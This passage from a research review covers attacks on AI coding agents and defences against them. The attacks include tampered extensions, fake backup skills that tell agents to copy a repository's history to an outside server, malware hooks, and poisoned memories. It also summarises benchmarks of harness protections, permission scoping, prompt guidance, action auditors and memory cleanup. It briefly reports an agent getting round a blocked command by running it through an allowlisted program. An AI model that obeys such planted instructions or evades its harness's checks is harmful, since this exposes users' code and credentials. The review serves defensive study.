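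*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two other campaigns from the same month, Gheist and Testmetest, in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to steal secrets and compromise automated workflows. Smith lists coding assistants' settings among the blind spots the campaigns revealed. An attacker with stolen credentials can write to a project directly, without tricking an agent into doing it.

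On 29 October, someone published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates it affected at most 5,000 users. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, even if the user never opened it. It sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote access. The remote access setup failed on most Mac and Windows computers because it needed administrator rights. Installing the clean version did not remove the changes the malware had already made.

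The tampered version of the extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account on Cursor's marketplace. A member of Anthropic's technical staff said that nobody had compromised the company's systems, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a version Anthropic had not built. By 2 November, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had explained how this happened. The attack exploited trust in a coding agent's publisher, but it was otherwise ordinary malware that ran through the extension's code and did not rely on project instructions or the agent's memory.

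In the most recent case, Unit 42 reported on 5 December that 531 web domains offered coding agents the same fake skill for backing up projects. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* (2026) explains that the skill told agents to connect the project to an unfamiliar outside server and copy its whole committed history there. That history can include passwords developers deleted long ago. The connection would also stay in the project's settings after the session.

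Almost all the domains with a recorded address were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, so a single operator may have created all 531 sites. Unit 42 did not connect to the server and does not know whether any agent followed the instructions. The pages are therefore good evidence that someone tried to influence agents, but they are not yet evidence that anything was stolen.

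### How far incident reports can be trusted

These incidents show, as experiments can't, that attackers actually target the files coding agents load, including settings, instruction files and skills. But the reports give almost no information about how often such attacks happen or succeed.

The large numbers mostly measure exposure. The 73 repositories, 42 repositories and 531 domains are places where an agent might have encountered malicious material, or where someone suspected it was present. Cursor's figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many people received the tampered extension, and the attacker's attempt at remote access would have failed on most of their computers.

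Forever Security's data come closest to showing how often these attacks occur. The company describes one planted file, and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads* reports that Claude Code started more than 1,300 sessions in Downloads folders on its customers' computers. These two figures can't be combined into an attack rate, because the file targeted Codex and the session count excludes Codex. Companies that buy agent monitoring may also differ from other users.

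Attacks that are easy to catch are also more likely to be reported. Forever Security's software detected the Downloads case because the agent tried to install a package known to be malicious. If the file had only contained instructions to write weaker code, the software might not have raised an alert. Miasma left malicious commits in public repositories, where anyone could examine them, while a false entry in an agent's private notes would be visible only to its user. None of the incidents described here involved poisoned memory, but that is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

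Most of the reports come from companies that benefit from concern about these attacks. Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, Google promotes its threat-detection service in its account, and Unit 42 belongs to a security vendor. This gives them a reason to emphasise the most alarming interpretation, though it doesn't make their findings false. Cursor's notice about its marketplace is stronger evidence in this respect because the company was admitting its own failure. Microsoft's statement is also stronger, though Microsoft admitted much less.

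OpenAI and Anthropic could supply some of the missing figures. When an agent loads an instruction file, the text normally goes to the company that runs the model. The companies could therefore count the sessions in which a known malicious file appeared, at least for customers whose data they are allowed to search.

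## Tests of defences and of cleaning up

Attackers already plant files for coding agents, so users need to know which protections limit the harm and how to repair the damage when protections fail. Most tests of protections cover a single session. Fewer tests cover recovery, and most of those concern memory.

### Protections in 40 harnesses

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, which examines ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses. Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 combinations from documentation and source code. Each rating needed agreement from at least three of the five raters, and a further review settled the 18 combinations without a majority. The study confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83, and left the other 112 unresolved.

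Of the 205 confirmed implementations, 109 were off by default. That count makes the products look less protected than they are. Automatic approval, one of the ten mechanisms, accounts for 26 of the 109 and is a risk rather than a protection. Another 30 are read-only modes, which would stop a coding agent from editing code if they were on by default. Without these two mechanisms, 53 of 144 implementations (37%) were off by default.

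Filters for prompt injection were the rarest mechanism, with four confirmed. The study can't show whether closed-source products are safer than open-source ones, because it left 53% of closed-source ratings unresolved, compared with 16% of open-source ratings.

### What happened when the settings changed

Zhu and colleagues then ran 2,500 trials on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme (an open-source command-line agent), all with the model GLM-5.2. They added misleading or malicious material to 23 coding tasks. Where a harness allowed it, they ran each task ten times with a mechanism on and ten times with it off, keeping other settings fixed. They left out audit logging, which records actions but doesn't block them.

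Their attack success rate is the share of checks passed, not the share of trials. In one task, an agent has to repair a job scheduler. Nine checks cover the user's task and five cover the attack, such as whether the agent deleted recovery data. Doing one of the five harmful things in every trial would give a 20% attack success rate, even though every trial involved harm. Tasks with more checks also count for more, so the result of the automatic approval test depends heavily on the scheduler task, which supplies five of its six attack checks.

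| Mechanism | What it does | Attack success, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Skips requests for permission | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Project trust | Keeps out an untrusted project's own settings and instructions | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Network isolation | Blocks unapproved network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | Permits only listed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
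| Command denylist | Blocks listed commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | Limit which outside tools the agent can use | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Path restriction | Limits which files the agent can use | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Injection filter | Flags hostile text in what the agent reads | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

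Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the mechanisms. The last row covers only gptme, where the change was two checks out of 60.

Project trust is the most relevant mechanism for persistent poisoning. Its average across the five harnesses is misleading because Gemini CLI would not start in an untrusted project, which stopped both the attack and the work. Without Gemini CLI, marking the project as untrusted reduced the attack success rate from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still passed every task check. In each of the four remaining harnesses, 30 or 31 of 60 attack checks succeeded. This suggests that the setting closed some routes completely and left others open, such as code that the agent downloaded during the task.

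The effect of automatic approval depends on who would otherwise review the requests. In these trials, the reviewer was another model, Qwen3.8-27B. A developer who approves everything without reading would get little protection from being asked. The harness also mattered: with the model reviewing requests, attack success ranged from 0% on Qwen Code to 81.7% on Codex. On Claude Code, skipping approval raised attack success from 43.3% to 100%, while the share of task checks passed fell slightly.

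Network isolation reduced the attack success rate by 56.3 percentage points and the task-check completion rate by 24.5 points. Of the 162 task checks lost, 161 needed the network, so isolation would interfere much less with work that can be done offline. In one task, blocking the package registry stopped both a malicious installation step and the installation the user had asked for.

Settings with the same purpose could work very differently in different products. Path restriction stopped every attack on Codex and gptme but made no difference on Claude Code, where 39 of 40 attack checks succeeded with or without it. The command allowlist had little effect on gptme. In one trial on Qwen Code, the harness refused to run a malicious program, and the agent then ran it through a program on the allowlist.

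All the trials used one model, and each ran for a single session in a fresh environment. They show how far a setting can limit a planted file's effects, but not whether the file would remain in later work.

### Limiting what each source of text can authorise

A harness often gives an agent broad permissions for the whole task, so hostile text only has to get the model to use them. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that fixes the permissions before the agent reads any project text. A separate model call, given only the user's request and the project's file names, predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness then stores the resulting limits where the agent can't change them.

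The harness then gives each sub-agent only part of these permissions. For example, the sub-agent that repairs the bug can edit source code, but the one that runs the tests can't. If the test results contain hostile instructions to change the source code, the sub-agent that reads them doesn't have permission to follow them.

Bouras and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3.5-Flash on five small Python repairs. They put the hostile text in five places, including AGENTS.md, a skill and the test output. Each row of the table covers 75 runs.

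| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it didn't forbid the ordinary project operations that the attacks used. With CapScope, the model still attempted the hostile action in 34 of 75 runs, so the protection came from the permissions, not the model's judgement.

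Three attacks succeeded against CapScope, all through AGENTS.md, in 15 runs with that file. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 4% to 48%, so the test is weak evidence of how well CapScope protects against poisoned instruction files. Bouras and colleagues explain that hostile text can influence how the agent divides up the work, and therefore which permissions a sub-agent gets.

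With CapScope, agents completed only slightly fewer repairs, but the mean time more than doubled, partly because they kept retrying blocked actions. A user could end such retries by rejecting the request, but the tests had no user. A missing permission caused only two of the seven failed repairs.

CapScope also can't prevent harm from an action that it allows. Permission to run the tests includes permission to run whatever code the test files contain, so CapScope alone would not stop the poisoned tests in the CIPR experiments. Bouras and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well.

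### Security guidance in the prompt

Another approach is to try to improve the agent's judgement without changing its permissions. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a document of up to 10,000 characters that contains descriptions of known threats and instructions to refuse them. A model writes the document in advance from examples of attacks. The harness puts it in the system prompt for the whole session, so the agent doesn't have to choose to load it, as it would with an ordinary skill.

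Guidance covering all the threat types in the benchmark reduced the success rate of harmful commands from 67.4% to 43.6%, averaged over six models. Guidance written for a single type of threat reduced it to 14.5%, but using such guidance requires knowing in advance which threat the agent will face.

These results are only indirect evidence about poisoned files, because the test gave agents harmful requests and didn't separately measure the effect of instructions planted in a project. A model may be more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request than a harmful step that looks like part of the user's work.

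The reduction may not come entirely from better judgement, either. With one version of the guidance, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, but 92.5% of its attempts failed, so the guidance may have made the agent worse at carrying out tasks in general. Wu and colleagues found that agents refused only 0.14% of 731 harmless task descriptions on safety grounds, but they didn't measure how often the agents completed harmless tasks.

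### Checking actions before they take effect

Hostile text may look harmless when the agent reads it and take effect only many steps later. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested auditors that check each action just before it affects another system, makes a lasting change or delivers a result. The auditor receives the task, the history so far and the proposed action, and decides whether to block the action.

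The researchers' own auditor breaks each action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount of a payment, and traces each part to its source. It blocks the action if two conditions are met. First, an untrusted source has materially changed a part without support from the user's task. Second, that source either steered the decision without the authority to do so or conflicts with other evidence. A simpler rule that blocked every action influenced by an untrusted source would have blocked 84% to 100% of the legitimate actions.

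The researchers tested the auditor on 3,112 actions from successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex and from matching runs without an attack. With Sonnet 5 as the auditing model, it caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of the other actions on Claude Code and 7.7% on Codex. The best competing method with the same model caught less than half of the attack actions and wrongly blocked more actions.

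As with the scanners for malicious skills, most of the auditor's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. It interrupted 5% to 7% of the attack-free runs that made outside or lasting changes, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all attack-free runs.

The auditing model also mattered. With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, the share of attack actions caught on Codex fell to 68%. In tasks involving memory and project state, it fell to 52%, compared with 79% for Sonnet 5. The auditor was also weak on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of attack actions, depending on the agent and the auditing model.

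Liu and colleagues replayed recorded runs rather than stopping a working agent. In nearly 90% of attacked runs with Sonnet 5, the first block would have come at an action that advanced the attack, but the study doesn't show what the agent would have done next or whether it could have finished the task safely. The auditor also reads the attacker's text, but the researchers didn't test attacks meant to mislead it.

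### Restricting what enters memory

A hostile note can't carry over into a later session if the agent never saves it. Dash and colleagues argue that defences should check what an agent writes to memory, because a false fact can look like ordinary information and pass a filter for hostile instructions.

The simplest restriction is to keep some conversations out of memory. Codex has a setting that does this for conversations with outside material. OpenAI's description of the setting doesn't mention text that the agent reads in a cloned repository. A user can also exclude a single conversation. OpenAI gives no test results for either control.

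GitHub's Copilot has more elaborate rules for memories shared by the people working on a repository. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, the agent saves facts about a repository only in response to actions by users with write access. While carrying out those actions, however, the agent may still read text written by people without write access. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and the agent checks the citation against the current code before using the fact. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) adds that memories expire after 28 days.

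GitHub (2026) tested these rules by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing parts of it. The company reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories. This is encouraging, but false memories with bad citations are fairly easy to catch. Checking the code would help less with a false claim about a team's preferences, which the code may neither support nor contradict.

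*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests another defence, which lets the agent save outside content but limits how the agent can use it. Each memory keeps a record of its origin, and a value from an untrusted source can't decide a consequential action, such as where to send data, unless it has separately gained more authority. None of 1,152 reproduced attacks succeeded, compared with 38.2% without the defence, and the agents completed just as many harmless tasks. The protection also held after eight intervening sessions. It would probably do less against a planted coding habit, which can cause harm through ordinary edits.

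Checking a note when it is written to memory also has limits. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that the check can examine the proposed note, its source and the existing memory, but can't show how the agent will later combine the note with others. Two notes that each look harmless could be misleading together.

Memory defences can also discard useful information. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four of them on ordinary conversations with no attack. A filter that checked memories when the agent retrieved them withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. None of the defences detectably reduced answer accuracy, and using all four added 4.5% to the number of tokens processed. The conversations didn't involve coding, where a missing project rule might matter more.

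Users also can't assume that a product's defences work. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system, and found that one of its two defences did not work in the configuration its developers shipped.

### Preventing a bad write and resisting stored text

All these write restrictions apply before hostile content enters memory, so they don't protect against a note that is already there or an instruction file that arrives with a cloned repository. Gadgil and colleagues studied the stage after hostile content has arrived.

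A defence can work well at one stage and fail at another. The safety reminder in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* stopped most attempts to write one rule to memory from images and PDFs, but didn't help once the rule was there. Conversely, Opus 4.7 often refused to follow planted text but left it in the file.

Limits on an agent's actions, such as CapScope's, can still help after hostile text has entered the context. They are less useful when the harm is in what the agent tells the user. The credit card recommendation in *Bad Memory*, for example, requires no permission to run a command or change a file.

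### What review, version control and signatures cover

Reviewing changes works best for text that is part of the project. Version control shows who changed a shared instruction file, skill or hook, and lets the team restore an earlier version. But this protection helps only if a reviewer notices the change and recognises the danger.

The project's history doesn't normally cover an agent's private notes. Codex and Claude Code both keep these in the user's home folder, outside the repository. OpenAI describes Codex's notes as generated files that users can inspect but shouldn't rely on editing by hand. The history also leaves out user-level hooks and settings, and the text a remote tool server sends may not be in any file the team controls.

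A digital signature can show that a package or note hasn't changed since someone signed it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a signature on a memory entry shows that an authorised component wrote the entry, but not that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin that can write to memory, its false entries will carry valid signatures. Neither signing a skill nor pinning it to one version protects the web pages the skill refers to.

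### Recovering from an attack

Recovery requires finding every altered file, setting and note; restoring a known good state; and replacing any credentials the attacker may have copied. Researchers have tested parts of the restoration step, but none of the tests described here covers the whole recovery process for a coding agent.

The search has to cover much more than the conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, a May 2026 attack that compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The malware added a hook that ran when Claude Code started and a task that ran when the editor VS Code opened the folder. Both restarted its credential-stealing program. The malware also searched the computer for other repositories to plant the same settings in.

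Clearing the chat history or changing the model would have left these settings in place. The analysis therefore recommends inspecting and rebuilding hooks, editor tasks, skills, plugins and any settings that synchronise between machines. This recommendation follows from how the malware worked, but the analysis doesn't show how often people find every change.

Memories can be stored in several places too. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that users review their own preferences in their personal settings, while a repository's owners review its shared facts elsewhere. A deleted note may also return if the agent summarises an old conversation again. *Commit graph*, a mirror of the Codex development log, records a command that erases all memories and marks old conversations so that Codex won't summarise them again.

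Restoring files from a backup has some experimental support. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested eight attacks on an agent's own files. Restoring the files worked after all eight when the agent could not access the backups. Backups the agent could access were enough to repair ordinary corruption, but not if the attack also destroyed them.

Each of these restorations also lost one legitimate update that the researchers had added. In a separate analysis of normal use, the median session changed one of the agent's state files. A team that discovers a poisoned note after several weeks may therefore have to either lose useful changes or check the changes one by one.

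Restoring only part of an agent's state can leave it with records that are no longer true. In an example from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent removed malicious code from a project and verified the result. The user then restored an earlier version of the files, which brought the code back, but the agent kept its record that the project had passed verification. A safe restoration would also have to cancel that record or repeat the check.

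Knowing where each entry came from helps in cleaning up poisoned memory. *memorywire* (2026) describes PurgeBench, a recovery test that plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store. A high score requires removing the bad entries, keeping the useful ones and preventing the bad ones from returning, so doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. A set of content detectors scored only 0.036 out of 1, because they checked for suspicious instructions and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible falsehoods. Using records of each entry's origin worked best. The developers of the memory format also created the test, so independent results would be useful.

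In the repair tests by Chen and colleagues, agents that cleaned up their own memories often lost harmless ones too.

Even after a bad memory is completely deleted, mistakes may remain in work based on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case where three memories contained the wrong name for a button in a web application. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong name. It answered correctly only after methods that also repeated the affected steps, including looking up the page. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to find the code written while the bad note was in use and check or redo it. The time-zone mistake described earlier persisted because nobody did this.

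Restoring files doesn't protect stolen credentials, which the owner has to cancel and replace. The owner can cancel the old credentials immediately from a clean machine, but should put new ones on the affected computer only after removing the malware, because malware like Mini Shai-Hulud can steal the replacements the next time the agent starts. The recovery tests described here cover files and memories, but none includes replacing credentials.
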